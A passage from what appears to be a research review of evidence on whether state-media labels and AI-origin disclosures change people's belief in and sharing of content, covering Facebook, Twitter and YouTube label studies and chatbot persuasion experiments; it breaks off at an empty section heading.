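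This complicates the calculation about inattention. A rise of 0.12 among a third of participants adds 0.04 to the overall average, which is about the China tag's entire estimated effect. The other two thirds therefore moved very little on average, but some of them could have become more doubtful and others less so. If so, a larger tag would strengthen both reactions and might not change the overall average.

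People could misread an origin label on AI in the same way. "Uses a model from a Chinese developer" might worry one customer, while a software engineer who gets good results from Qwen could take it as a recommendation. A notice that stated the specific concern, such as where customers' messages go, would leave readers less to assume.

### What people infer from a missing label

Platforms cannot label everything, and when some false headlines carry warnings, people may find the headlines without warnings more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *The Implied Truth Effect*.

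When fact-checkers tag some headlines as false, readers can sensibly infer that an untagged headline is more likely to be true. Suppose a reader thinks half of all headlines are false, and believes that fact-checkers examine 40 percent of them and tag every false one they find. Out of 100 headlines, the checkers would tag 20, leaving 80 untagged, of which 50 are true. The reader should now give an untagged headline a 62.5 percent chance of being true, up from 50 percent. Pennycook and colleagues showed with a formal model that the inference goes in this direction whatever the exact figures.

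They then tested it with 5,271 people on Mechanical Turk, adding "disputed" tags to half of the false headlines that one group saw. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tags lowered the perceived accuracy of the tagged headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings rose to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The gain for untagged headlines was about a third of the loss for tagged ones, but on a real platform, untagged falsehoods may far outnumber tagged ones, so the small gain could add up to more than the loss. Of the participants asked, 21.5 percent thought that untagged headlines had been checked and verified.

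In a second experiment with 1,568 people, Pennycook and colleagues stamped "FALSE" on most false headlines and, for one group, "TRUE" on most true ones. The "TRUE" stamps eliminated the implied truth effect, because it was now clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

Betzer and colleagues looked for the effect that Pennycook and colleagues found and saw no evidence of it, but their test does not settle much. It measured whether people who had seen fact-check labels then rated true tweets as more accurate, so it did not cover state-media tags. Every false tweet shown to that group carried a label, so nobody could have been misled by an unlabelled one. The test was also too imprecise to find a small effect. Their 2023 draft estimates the effect at −0.017 with a standard error of 0.040, which gives an interval from about −0.10 to 0.06. The effect that Pennycook and colleagues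 found would be about 0.03 on the same scale, well inside that range.

Labels on AI-generated pictures have had a similar effect. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about news posts with pictures. The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. People seem to have treated the label as a guide to whether the claim was true, although it only described how the picture was made.

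AI origin labels could have large gaps. A customer who sees "uses a model from a Chinese developer" on one travel site may assume that a site without the notice uses an American model, when it actually uses a renamed copy of Qwen. The remedy that worked for Pennycook and colleagues would require every company to name its model's country, including the United States, so that a missing notice would mean only that nobody had supplied the information. The picture study suggests that even then, a reader who sees "American model" may take it to mean that the answer is correct.

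### Paid participants and compulsory reading

All the experiments on state-media labels described here used paid volunteers from Mechanical Turk, who differ from the public in ways that researchers can only partly correct. In Nassetta and Gross's first experiment, 63 percent were men and 60 percent had a degree. Betzer and colleagues' first thousand or so recruits included 612 Democrats and 295 Republicans, counting those who leaned either way, so the researchers recruited extra Republicans. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a UK probability sample, drawn at random from the population, and found that labeling text as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy. None of the studies covered here tested state-media labels on a sample of that kind.

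Betzer and colleagues' participants had passed attention checks, saw each tweet on its own and had to answer a question about it, so they probably read more carefully than someone scrolling through Twitter. Even fewer people would notice a small grey tag on a real feed. But the question repeated the tweet's main claim, so some participants may have answered it without looking at the tweet or its tag.

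Evidence beyond these experiments also suggests modest effects. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, supplies badges that appear next to links. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers query misinformation and interventions to address it* reports that the badges led people who consumed a lot of unreliable news to visit more credible sources. But the researchers concluded that such subtle information may be too weak to change how people in general judge a source.

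Most of these studies also measured beliefs within minutes. Shen, Shoenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of state-sponsored political posts on perceived credibility and persuasion*, asked people about political posts right after reading and after a delay. At first, people found posts from state-controlled media less credible and less persuasive than posts from a non-governmental organisation, but the difference shrank with time. If origin labels on AI work the same way, a customer who reads a notice on the first screen of a chat may trust the answer less that day but later remember it without that doubt.

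## Do state-media labels reduce sharing?

Sharing of state media fell after Facebook and Twitter introduced their labels in 2020, and it rose after Twitter removed them in 2023. In experiments, labels have also made people less willing to share posts from some countries. But Twitter stopped recommending accounts when it labelled them, and Facebook may have shown labelled posts to fewer people, so the labels probably caused only part of the decline. This matters for AI because a notice that an assistant uses a Chinese model would not reduce the number of people who see its answers.

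Labels could reduce sharing even if, as Betzer and colleagues found, Twitter's tags had no measurable effect on belief. A reader may believe an RT clip but not repost it because he doesn't want friends to see "Russia state-affiliated media" under his post. Readers may also repost clips they don't believe, for example because the clips make them angry.

### Estimating what would have happened without a label

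To measure a label's effect, researchers have to compare what people shared with what they would have shared without the label. In an experiment, they can show the label to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with everyone else. Outside researchers can rarely do this on a real platform, because the platform usually labels an outlet for everyone at once.

Researchers usually estimate a label's effect by comparing how often people shared an outlet's posts before and after it was labelled. Suppose that people shared RT's posts 1,000 times a week before the label and 700 times a week afterwards. The label caused the whole fall of 300 only if sharing would otherwise have stayed at 1,000, and it might have fallen anyway in a quiet week for news. Researchers can improve the estimate by also tracking similar outlets that have no label. If sharing of those outlets fell from 1,000 to 900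 over the same weeks, the label probably accounts for 200 of the 300. But this comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect if the platform also penalises labelled outlets in some other way, because the unlabelled outlets escape that penalty too.

### Experiments on willingness to share

*Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* (Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on Facebook's "state-controlled media" label, followed by an analysis of counts from Facebook. According to Engadget's *Facebook's 'state-controlled media' labels appear to reduce engagement*, the first experiment had about 1,200 participants with US-based Facebook accounts. Participants saw posts with or without the label. The label made people less willing to engage with Russian and Chinese posts, but only if they noticed it.

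The finding that labels work only on people who notice them is less secure than a comparison between people randomly assigned to see a label and people assigned to see none, because noticing was not random. People who notice a small tag may be more careful or suspicious readers, who might have shared less from RT anyway. Still, it is hard to see how a label could affect someone who missed it.

In the second experiment, about 2,000 American users were less willing to engage with posts labelled as Chinese or Russian state media, but responded positively to posts labelled as Canadian. The researchers also found that people were much more likely to notice the labels after a short training that told them the labels existed and tested them on what they meant. They recommend that platforms announce and explain their labels.

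Participants in these experiments reported what they intended to do, and their answers had no consequences for them. Someone who tells a researcher she would not share a post may still share it when a friend would enjoy it.

A label that points to a fault in the post itself may have a larger effect. In a randomised trial with 1,187 people, Jose, Geeng and colleagues (*What's in a Label?*, 2025) labelled posts that used propaganda techniques, such as faulty reasoning or appeals to emotion. Participants were 2.4 times less likely to say they would share the labelled posts.

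### Facebook before and after the labels

Moravec and colleagues' third study compared engagement with state-controlled outlets' posts before and after Facebook added the labels in June 2020. Engadget reports that sharing of the labelled posts fell by 34 percent and likes by 46 percent. The study measured real behaviour but had no randomized control group. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell how much of the fall came from the labels and how much from Facebook's ranking algorithm, which the company does not open to outsiders.

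The size of the fall is a reason for doubt. If a label affects only people who notice it, at least 46 percent of the people who would otherwise have liked these posts must have noticed the label to produce a 46 percent fall in likes, even if everyone who noticed held back because of it. If only half of those who noticed held back, 92 percent must have noticed. Yet Wolczynski thinks many users probably missed the labels, because Facebook introduced them quietly.

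The figure is more plausible because an outlet's followers see its label on many posts and need to notice it only once. A modest reaction among readers could also lead to a larger fall overall, because Facebook may show a post to fewer people if it gets fewer likes early on. That extra fall would still be an effect of the label, unlike a fall caused by Facebook deciding to demote labelled posts.

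The figure is less plausible because Facebook at first labelled individual posts only in the United States. If the researchers counted likes worldwide, as a post's public total does, many people who could have liked these posts never saw a label on them.

Facebook began blocking these outlets' advertisements to Americans 13 days after the labels appeared. The block probably explains little of the fall, since Gleicher wrote that the outlets rarely advertised in the United States.

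Counting an outlet's own posts also misses people who share its articles in other ways. In *Facebook failing to label 91% of posts containing Russian propaganda about Ukraine*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported finding 1,304 Facebook posts containing popular articles from four Russian state outlets, 91 percent of them without a label. A reader who was embarrassed to share a labelled post from RT's page could have pasted the link into a new post, often without a label appearing.

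### Twitter's labels in 2020

*The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2023) analysed 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts, posted before and after Twitter began labelling such accounts in August 2020. Compared with the trend in the accounts' earlier tweets, sharing fell as soon as the labels appeared and stayed lower in the long term, particularly for political content. The immediate fall is useful evidence that the labels reduced sharing, because a gradual loss of interest in Chinese news would not have begun on the day Twitter changed its policy.

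But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of Twitter's limits on recommending the labeled accounts, which made those accounts harder to find. The China Media Project, a research group, reports that a Twitter search for "china daily" in January 2021 did not bring up the official *China Daily* account.

The same group compared 33 Chinese accounts over the 50 days before and after the change. The three with the most followers, CGTN, Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, each lost more than 20 percent of their likes and shares per tweet. *Global Times* received 31 percent fewer likes. The group did not adjust for changes in follower counts and warned that its analysis did not necessarily prove that Twitter's policy caused the fall.

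Twitter had better evidence about the recommendation limits. In a controlled experiment, it found that they cut the reach of Russian state media tweets by 30 percent, according to NPR's *Twitter once muzzled Russian and Chinese state propaganda. That's over now* (2023). People cannot like or share tweets they do not see, so if the limits had a similar effect on Chinese accounts, they could have caused the whole fall of just over 20 percent without any effect from the labels.

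A later change supports the same conclusion. When Twitter imposed the limits on Russian government accounts at the start of the war in Ukraine, engagement per tweet fell by 25 percent. Twitter had begun labelling government accounts in 2020, so many of these accounts probably already had labels when the limits began. The war also changed how people saw Russian officials, so the limits may not have caused all of the fall.

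Sharing fell more for political content, which is the best evidence that the labels had an effect beyond that of Twitter's limits on recommendations. The limits would reduce the audience for nonpolitical tweets too, whereas a reader who sees "China state-affiliated media" has more reason to hesitate over a tweet about Taiwan than over one about pandas. iPanda, a Chinese state broadcaster's account that posts almost only about giant pandas, received over 50 percent more likes and retweets per tweet after the change. One popular account proves little, and Twitter may have recommended political tweets more often than others before it imposed the limits, in which case the limits alone could explain the larger fall. But if readers do mainly heed labels on political content, a notice that a hotel booking assistant uses a Chinese model might matter to them about as little as the label on iPanda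 seems to have.

### YouTube's labels and two kinds of viewer

Bradshaw and colleagues compared videos from five state-funded channels posted in the three days before and the three days after YouTube introduced its notice on 2 February 2018. They counted likes, and they read and classified 8,071 comments on 88 of the most discussed videos.

| Channel | Likes per 1,000 views, before | Likes per 1,000 views, after | Critical comments, before | Critical comments, after |
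|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jazeera English | 10.4 | 8.7 | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| CGTN (China) | 1.8 | 1.1 | 25.7% | 28.0% |
| RT (Russia) | 18.4 | 7.1 | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| TRT World (Turkey) | 16.6 | 9.2 | 27.9% | 44.8% |
| Voice of America | 5.0 | 3.3 | 34.2% | 34.7% |

All five channels received fewer likes per view, but the researchers found a statistically significant fall only for RT. Even that result is doubtful, because the reported p-value of 0.006 doesn't match the test statistic of −1.99, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.05. If the true figure is 0.05, the evidence is weak, because the chance that at least one of five tests reaches that level by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

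The comments are harder to interpret. The researchers' regression implies that after YouTube labelled RT, the share of comments attacking it as a source fell from about 9% to about 3%. They suggest that the label may have discouraged people who came across RT by chance from liking its videos, while regular viewers, who write more of the comments, dismissed it because it challenged their opinions. TRT World's commenters became more critical, perhaps because fewer of them had known about its ties to the Turkish government.

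The news could also explain part of this. The videos covered Donald Trump's State of the Union address on 30 January and the shooting down of a Russian pilot over Syria on 3 February. RT's audience may have had more sympathetic things to write about the pilot. With only three days on each side, one story can change the results for a whole channel.

YouTube showed the notice only in the United States at the time, and the researchers could not tell which commenters were there. Some of the people they counted as reacting to the notice therefore never saw it, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

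### Twitter without labels in 2023

Twitter removed its state-media labels on 20 and 21 April 2023. For the NewsGuard report *X's Unchecked Propaganda*, Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang (2023) counted likes and reposts on 12 English-language accounts belonging to Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. The total rose 70 percent, from 2.93 million in the 90 days before the change to 4.98 million in the 90 days after it. The accounts posted almost the same amount in both periods, so the average per post rose from about 47 to about 79.

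The gains were uneven. The rise in RT's total from 1.3 million to 2.5 million made up more than half of the increase for all 12 accounts. Iran's Press TV gained 97 percent and *Global Times* 26 percent.

The NewsGuard researchers described the impact of removing the labels as "immediate and dramatic", but Twitter had already begun recommending state media again. DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023) tracked 42 accounts belonging to RT, CGTN and Press TV. Several had been losing followers for months but began gaining them around 29 March, while the labels were still in place. On 6 April, Twitter edited its published policy to delete its promise not to recommend such accounts. Former employees told NPR that the company had deliberately lifted the limits on recommending them.

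Those three weeks come close to isolating the effect of the limits. Klepper (2023) reported on 24 April, in *Twitter changes stoke Russian, Chinese disinformation*, that Reset, a London non-profit, had found a 33 percent rise in views of Russian state media. The labels had been gone for only a few days by then, so most of the rise probably came from lifting the limits. Follower gains were often small. RT Arabic, for example, went from just under 5.23 million followers to just over 5.24 million, and some RT and CGTN accounts kept losing followers.

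Twitter's earlier experiment allows a rough estimate of how much the lifted limits contributed to NewsGuard's 70 percent. If the limits cut reach by 30 percent, lifting them would raise it by about 43 percent, because 1 ÷ 0.70 is about 1.43. The limits were probably absent for the last 23 of the 90 days before the labels disappeared. If a day's engagement under the limits counts as 1, and engagement rises in step with reach, then:

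before = 67 × 1 + 23 × 1.43 ≈ 100

after = 90 × 1.43 ≈ 129

Lifting the limits would therefore have raised the count by about 29 percent, even if removing the labels had no effect. To explain the full 70 percent increase, lifting the limits would have had to multiply daily engagement by about 2.2. That is possible, since Twitter's "For You" feed in 2023 may have relied more on recommendations than the version Twitter tested. If lifting the limits had a smaller effect, something else also raised engagement.

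Removing the labels is one possible explanation. Another, which Sadeghi and colleagues point to, is that nine of the 12 accounts apparently had the platform's paid subscription, which ranked their replies higher and made them eligible for recommendation. The platform's users were also changing, as NPR, PBS and other American news organisations stopped posting after Twitter labelled them. The protests in France that summer gave Press TV material for one of its most popular posts, a meme mocking President Emmanuel Macron.

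After the changes, RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, thanked Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, and wrote, "Now you can even find me in a search." A CGTN reporter celebrated the removal of the label.

A rise in engagement also does not necessarily mean that more falsehoods spread. The NewsGuard researchers found that the most popular posts after the change contained no blatant falsehoods. Many were memes and propaganda aimed at Western governments. A fact-check label would not have applied to most of these posts, but a label naming the government behind them would have.

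## Does the effect depend on party and on the country named?

A label's effect probably depends on the country it names. It may also depend on party, but the evidence for that comes mostly from one comparison in one experiment. Opposite reactions can cancel out in an average across all participants.

### Warnings on election memes

Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021) compare the two parties in the most detail, in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*. They recruited 1,483 Americans through Mechanical Turk on 22 and 23 October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. They focused on posts by foreign agents posing as ordinary Americans, whereas Twitter's tags and YouTube's notices covered outlets that published under their own names.

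The researchers asked each person which party they supported or leaned towards and whether they used Facebook or Twitter more, then showed them a post that matched both answers. Democrats saw a misleading meme about Republicans suppressing votes, and Republicans saw one about Democrats committing voter fraud. The researchers modelled both memes on real disinformation and used the same pictures and wording for the Facebook and Twitter versions.

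Within each group, they randomly assigned people to see the post with no alert, an alert that the account belonged to the Russian government, or an alert that it belonged to a foreign government. One version read "Determined by Twitter to be a Russian government account". The alert appeared beside the post with a conspicuous warning symbol, and they told participants to read carefully because questions would follow. Far more people probably noticed these alerts than the small grey tags that Betzer and colleagues tested.

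Participants then said whether the claim was true, and how likely they would be to like the post, share it, start a conversation about it offline, or join one. The table gives the size of each group and every statistically significant change (p < .05) compared with people in the same column who saw no alert.

| | Facebook, Democrats | Facebook, Republicans | Twitter, Democrats | Twitter, Republicans |
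|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number who saw no alert | 185 | 182 | 75 | 54 |
| Number who saw the Russian alert | 177 | 173 | 89 | 66 |
| Number who saw the foreign alert | 156 | 184 | 90 | 52 |
| Believed the claim | Russian alert: down 18.6 points | No clear change | Russian alert: down 23.2 points; foreign alert: down 26.4 | Foreign alert: down 16.8 points |
| Would like the post | No clear change | No clear change | Both alerts: lower | Both alerts: lower |
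| Would share it | No clear change | No clear change | Russian alert: lower | Both alerts: lower |
| Would start a conversation about it | Both alerts: lower | No clear change | Foreign alert: lower | No clear change |
| Would join a conversation about it | Russian alert: lower | No clear change | No clear change | Foreign alert: lower |

Of these 40 comparisons, 16 are significant, and chance would produce about two, so the alerts almost certainly changed some answers. On Twitter they affected both Democrats and Republicans. On Facebook they lowered Democrats' belief in the claim and made them less keen to talk about it, but not less willing to like or share it. Republicans on Facebook didn't respond to either alert on any of the five questions.

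Even the alerts that reduced belief left many people believing the claim. The published model implies that, among Democratic women on Facebook who live outside the South and are otherwise average for their group, about 66 percent would believe the claim with no alert and about 48 percent with the Russian alert. Among such Republican women on Twitter, belief would fall from about 93 percent to about 76 percent with the foreign alert.

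The Twitter results come from small groups. The analysis of belief covers only 149 Republicans who preferred Twitter, or about 50 for each version of the post. The estimate for the foreign alert is therefore imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from roughly 3 to 42 points. Both alerts are also compared with the same group of 54 people. If that group happened to include unusually many people inclined to believe the post, both alerts would look effective on every question. The six significant results for these Republicans are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

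### How much of the difference is about party

The parties differed clearly in only one place. Among Facebook users, the Russian alert lowered Democrats' belief and left Republicans' belief about where it was. In the statistical model, the effect was −0.77 for Democrats (standard error 0.26) and +0.20 for Republicans (standard error 0.29). The gap can be compared with its own uncertainty:

0.97 ÷ √(0.26² + 0.29²) ≈ 2.5

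A gap of 2.5 standard errors would rarely arise by chance, but it is the largest of four gaps, one for each of the two alerts on each of the two platforms. The other three are 1.4, 0.5 and 0.2 standard errors. For the Russian alert on Twitter, the two parties' results were almost identical.

The design also makes the Facebook gap hard to interpret. No Democrat saw the fraud meme and no Republican saw the suppression meme, so the fraud claim may have been harder to dislodge in readers of either party.

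The platform is a further complication, because people chose for themselves whether to use Facebook or Twitter. Republicans on Facebook differed from Republicans on Twitter at least as much as they differed from Democrats on Facebook. Arnold and colleagues had expected people with authoritarian attitudes to be harder to influence, but their *Independent variable descriptions appendix* shows that the two Republican groups scored nearly the same on that measure, averaging 2.09 and 2.02 on a scale from 0 to 4. The groups were also similar in age and education. The researchers conclude that something is distinct about Republicans who prefer Facebook or about how they use it, and leave the explanation to later research. The difference could also be due to chance, because the Twitter groups were small.

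Betzer and colleagues found no significant party difference. Their test was cleaner in one respect, because Democrats and Republicans saw the same tweets. But each of the five groups had only about 245 Democrats and 220 Republicans, so the result doesn't exclude a modest difference. Judging by the published standard error for the three tags together, a gap between the parties would have had to reach about 0.12 to be distinguishable from chance, which is more than half the average effect of the fact-check labels. Most participants also overlooked the tags, which left little reaction that could differ by party.

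Nassetta and Gross's first experiment found a party difference in which viewers the unlabelled RT clip persuaded. Which viewers heeded the notice is a separate question.

The claim that labels work differently by party rests on one comparison among Facebook users, in an experiment where the parties saw different messages. I would not base a disclosure rule on it.

People's news habits may predict a label's effect better than their party does. The RAND report *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* describes a randomised trial in which Americans saw real Russian propaganda. A label made people less willing to "like" it, but only in some of the groups that the researchers had defined by news consumption. News habits overlap with party, though, and the result would also need repeating.

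Researchers have three main explanations for why reactions to a label vary. People may already dislike the country it names, they may agree with the message too strongly to care who sent it, or they may distrust whoever applied the label.

### Dislike of the country

If dislike drives the response, a label naming an unpopular country should lower belief, and one naming a popular country should raise it or have no effect. Two studies partly fit this prediction. Tao and Horiuchi's unpublished study, *Can you spot misinformation?*, compared state-media tags for authoritarian and democratic countries. Tags naming authoritarian countries had no effect on how accurate people thought the posts were, but tags naming democracies raised the ratings. According to Betzer and colleagues, the tags for Canada and Japan accounted for the increase, and the tag for China had no effect.

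Moravec and colleagues' experiments on Facebook's labels found a similar result for Canada but a seemingly conflicting one for China, where the label had a negative effect. But they measured willingness to engage with posts, not how accurate people thought the posts were.

A Canadian label might help a post because readers like Canada, but also because they may associate the label with a public broadcaster like the CBC. Readers would infer much less from the country's name on an AI model, because they don't associate Canadian developers with any particular way of training models.

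Betzer and colleagues tested the dislike explanation and found nothing to support it. They chose China because about 89 percent of Americans had a negative view of it, and Serbia because the largest share of Americans, 46 percent, were neutral. More of their own participants were favourable to Serbia (40.7 percent) than to China (19.1 percent). The researchers predicted that false tweets would seem less accurate with the China tag than with the Serbia tag, but the difference was 0.010 on the four-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.079 to 0.059. A tag that named no country had about the same effect as either. In their *Additional results appendix* (2025), they also compared participants who felt warmly and coldly towards China or Serbia, and found no evidence that those feelings changed the response to the tags.

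That null result could come from inattention. It also doesn't cover popular countries, because most Americans like neither China nor Serbia. The positive results for Canada and Japan may reflect a real effect that appears only for popular countries.

Arnold and colleagues tested two alerts, one naming Russia and the other an unnamed "foreign government". On Facebook, only the Russia alert significantly lowered Democrats' belief, which fits the idea that Democrats were particularly worried about Russia in 2020. But the difference between the two alerts was only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On Twitter, the "foreign government" alert lowered belief at least as much as the Russia alert in both parties. Among Republicans on Twitter, the Russia alert lowered belief by 8.3 points, which fell just short of significance. The researchers suggest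 that Republicans might respond more to alerts naming China or Iran, which they did not test.

The alert that named no country may have worked because it exposed a deception: the post appeared to come from an American, and the alert attributed it to a foreign government account. Even a reader with no feelings about Russia has reason to distrust someone who lies about who they are. State-media tags don't expose this kind of deception. An AI label could expose something similar if a company has presented a renamed Chinese model as its own. But Airbnb openly acknowledges using Qwen, so a label there would only identify a supplier, and any effect would depend on the reader's opinion of China.

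### RT with and without disclosure

Fisher (2020), in *Demonizing the enemy*, showed Americans an RT article that criticised the Ukrainian government over human rights violations. He varied whether they knew the article's source and whether they knew the intentions of the Russian-funded network behind it. Reading the article lowered their opinion of Ukraine whether or not they knew where it came from.

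Carter and Carter (2021), in *Questioning More*, found that exposure to RT raised support for the United States withdrawing from its role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect appeared in both parties and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT. RT did not change people's views of American domestic politics or of the Russian government.

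Disclosure may reduce an effect without eliminating it. If, hypothetically, RT raised support by 18 points without disclosure and by 11 points with it, the effect would persist, but disclosure would have removed more than a third of it. Fisher's conclusion that awareness doesn't weaken foreign propaganda is stronger because he compared people who knew the source with people who didn't.

Both studies fit poorly with Nassetta and Gross's second experiment, in which an on-screen notice seemed to cancel the damage that an RT clip did to trust in American news. Subject matter could explain some of the difference. Most Americans have watched CNN or NBC and can rely on their own opinion once a notice has made them doubt RT. Few know much about human rights in Ukraine, and readers may reasonably give some weight to a specific accusation even from a biased source, because biased sources also report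 true things. Carter and Carter similarly argue that outside propaganda shifts beliefs about foreign affairs more easily than beliefs about conditions at home.

That doesn't explain why Carter and Carter found that RT had no effect on views of domestic politics while Nassetta and Gross's clip lowered trust in American news outlets, which is a domestic subject by most definitions. The studies used different material and asked different questions, and either difference could explain the mismatch.

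Prior knowledge matters in Fisher's results too. He found some evidence that explaining RT's intentions reduced the article's influence on people with more political awareness, while people who knew little about Ukraine became more likely to think badly of the country. A label seems to work only if the reader already knows something relevant. This is discouraging for labels on AI assistants, because people often ask them about subjects they don't know. A customer can check a hotel price on another website in seconds, but a student who asks for a summary of a border dispute she has never heard of has only the label to help her judge the answer.

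### Agreement with the message

People might ignore a label when they agree with the message. A Democrat who already suspects Republicans of suppressing votes has little reason to change her mind when she learns that a Russian agent agrees with her. Arnold and colleagues' experiment is poorly suited to testing this because everyone in it saw a meme that flattered their own side. To separate the effect of agreement from that of party, researchers would have to randomly assign members of each party to see one meme or the other.

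The experiment's results count somewhat against the idea that agreement makes people resistant. Republicans on Twitter were the group most inclined to believe their meme, at about 93 percent without an alert, and the foreign alert still changed their belief. Republicans on Facebook started lower, at around 78 percent by the same model, and the alert didn't change theirs. If the idea were right, the Twitter group should have been harder to move.

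Twitter's "disputed" tags are evidence on the other side, because they backfired among politically knowledgeable Trump voters. Those voters may have reacted that way because they agreed with the tagged tweets or because they distrusted Twitter.

A message can also serve the interests of the state behind it, so a careful reader would doubt Chinese state media more on Xinjiang than on the weather. Betzer and colleagues tested whether the tags worked better on false tweets that concerned the tagged country and found no measurable difference. However, the tweets mentioned Xinjiang and Srebrenica without naming China or Serbia, and the researchers suspect that some participants didn't make the connection. Similarly, a "Chinese developer" label on an AI model's answer about Xinjiang is a useful warning only if the reader knows why China's government would care about the subject.

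### Trust in the labeller

The alerts in Arnold and colleagues' experiment said that the platform had judged the post, so someone who thinks Twitter is biased might read "Determined by Twitter" as a reason to believe the post. Similar distrust could explain why Republicans on Facebook resisted the alerts. But Republicans on Twitter didn't resist, so the explanation works only if they trusted Twitter much more than Republicans on Facebook trusted Facebook. The survey asked whether the two companies could police misuse of their platforms, but the published models don't include the answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

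The RT experiments do not settle the question either. The researchers made the disclosure themselves, in a survey where supporters of both parties had little reason to suspect them, and it made little difference to anyone.

There is better evidence that the effect depends on trust in state media, though it comes from an unplanned analysis by Betzer and colleagues of the third of their participants who trusted state media at least moderately. Only 74 of the 2,555 participants (2.9 percent) said they had a great deal of trust. The China tag raised belief by 0.123 in the trusting group. Its effect differed by 0.216 between that group and people with little confidence in state media, so it must have lowered belief by about 0.09 among people with little confidence. A small average effect can hide opposite reactions like these, which have no obvious connection to party. Betzer and colleagues suggest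 testing a clearer term than "state media", or a short explanation of what it means.

Under the disclosure plan that American officials discussed, the travel company itself would name its supplier on its website. None of these experiments tested such a notice. A company has no obvious motive to claim falsely that it uses a Chinese model, so customers in both parties may believe the notice more readily than the same statement from Twitter or a government agency, whatever they conclude about the model.

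## How do people react when told which country an AI system comes from?

In the most direct experiment so far, Americans who debated with a chatbot changed their minds by similar amounts whether they thought it was American or Chinese. Before the debate, they trusted the supposedly Chinese chatbot's intentions slightly less, but they argued with it in much the same way. Few other researchers have varied an AI system's stated nationality, so the rest of the evidence comes mainly from opinion polls, download figures and research on other kinds of label.

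### One chatbot with two nationalities

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, recruited American adults in April 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read about either DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were really GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then almost two years old.

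Participants rated their trust in the model and their agreement with one of two claims, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. They then debated the claim for three rounds with the chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue against whatever view the participant held.

The chatbot was persuasive. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with its side, the average participant moved from 25.4 to 35.8.

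| Measure | When | American and Chinese labels compared |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model's benevolence and integrity | Before the debate | Lower for the Chinese label, by 0.26 standard deviations (p = .009) |
| Trust in its competence | Before the debate | No difference (p = .976) |
| Messages disparaging the AI or its origin | During the debate | 4 of 543 (American), 6 of 666 (Chinese) |
| Change of opinion | After the debate | No significant difference (p = .302) |
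| Perceived objectivity | After the debate | No significant difference (p = .216) |

The one clear difference is small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had read about the American model would be more trusting about 57% of the time.

Liu and colleagues asked all 443 participants to recall the model's name and country, and excluded the 40 who got either wrong. At least nine in ten participants therefore noticed the label, so inattention can't explain these results, though it might explain those for Twitter's tags.

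Dropping those 40 people may have made the two groups less comparable. Judging by the message counts in the table, 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group. Random assignment would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 20. Perhaps more people forgot "DiscoveryAI" than "ZhengheAI", in which case the American group lost more of its careless readers.

The label was also mild. It named the developer's country but did not mention the Chinese government, and the introduction praised both models as state-of-the-art, which a disclosure notice would not do. American and Chinese interests did not obviously conflict on either claim, and the chatbot was always polite. The researchers suggest that the label might matter more if the chatbot argued about Taiwan or trade, or if it behaved suspiciously.

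### A warning about bias had a larger effect

People do resist a chatbot when they have a specific reason to think it is biased against them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) surveyed 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

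Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Belief in the misconception, measured from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one, so the stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent interval 16 to 40 percent). The shorter warning reduced it by 23 percent. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

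Both warnings worked better than a message about bias in general that named no party. This may help explain why "Chinese" had a weak effect in the other experiment. A Democrat who reads that a chatbot favours Republicans can guess which way its answers on taxes might lean, but few people know which side a Chinese developer would take on whether social media makes people stupid.

The two experiments may also disagree less than they seem to. A 28 percent cut in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have been about 2.9 points, or roughly 0.16 standard deviations. With 403 participants, they had less than a 40 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. Their equivalence test ruled out only differences larger than 0.28 standard deviations (about 5 points, or half the chatbot's whole effect).

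A second measure makes a hidden effect of that size less likely. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, rated how far each message agreed with the claim, without being told which label the participant had seen. Participants' messages moved towards the chatbot's position by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. But these ratings only modestly matched participants' own reports of how much their opinions had changed.

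The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people more resistant to accurate arguments. Of those who read no warning, 34.4 percent completely reversed their misconception, compared with 22.1 percent of those who read the stronger warning. An origin label with a similar effect would make people resist a Chinese model's good advice as well as its propaganda.

### Whether the subject is local

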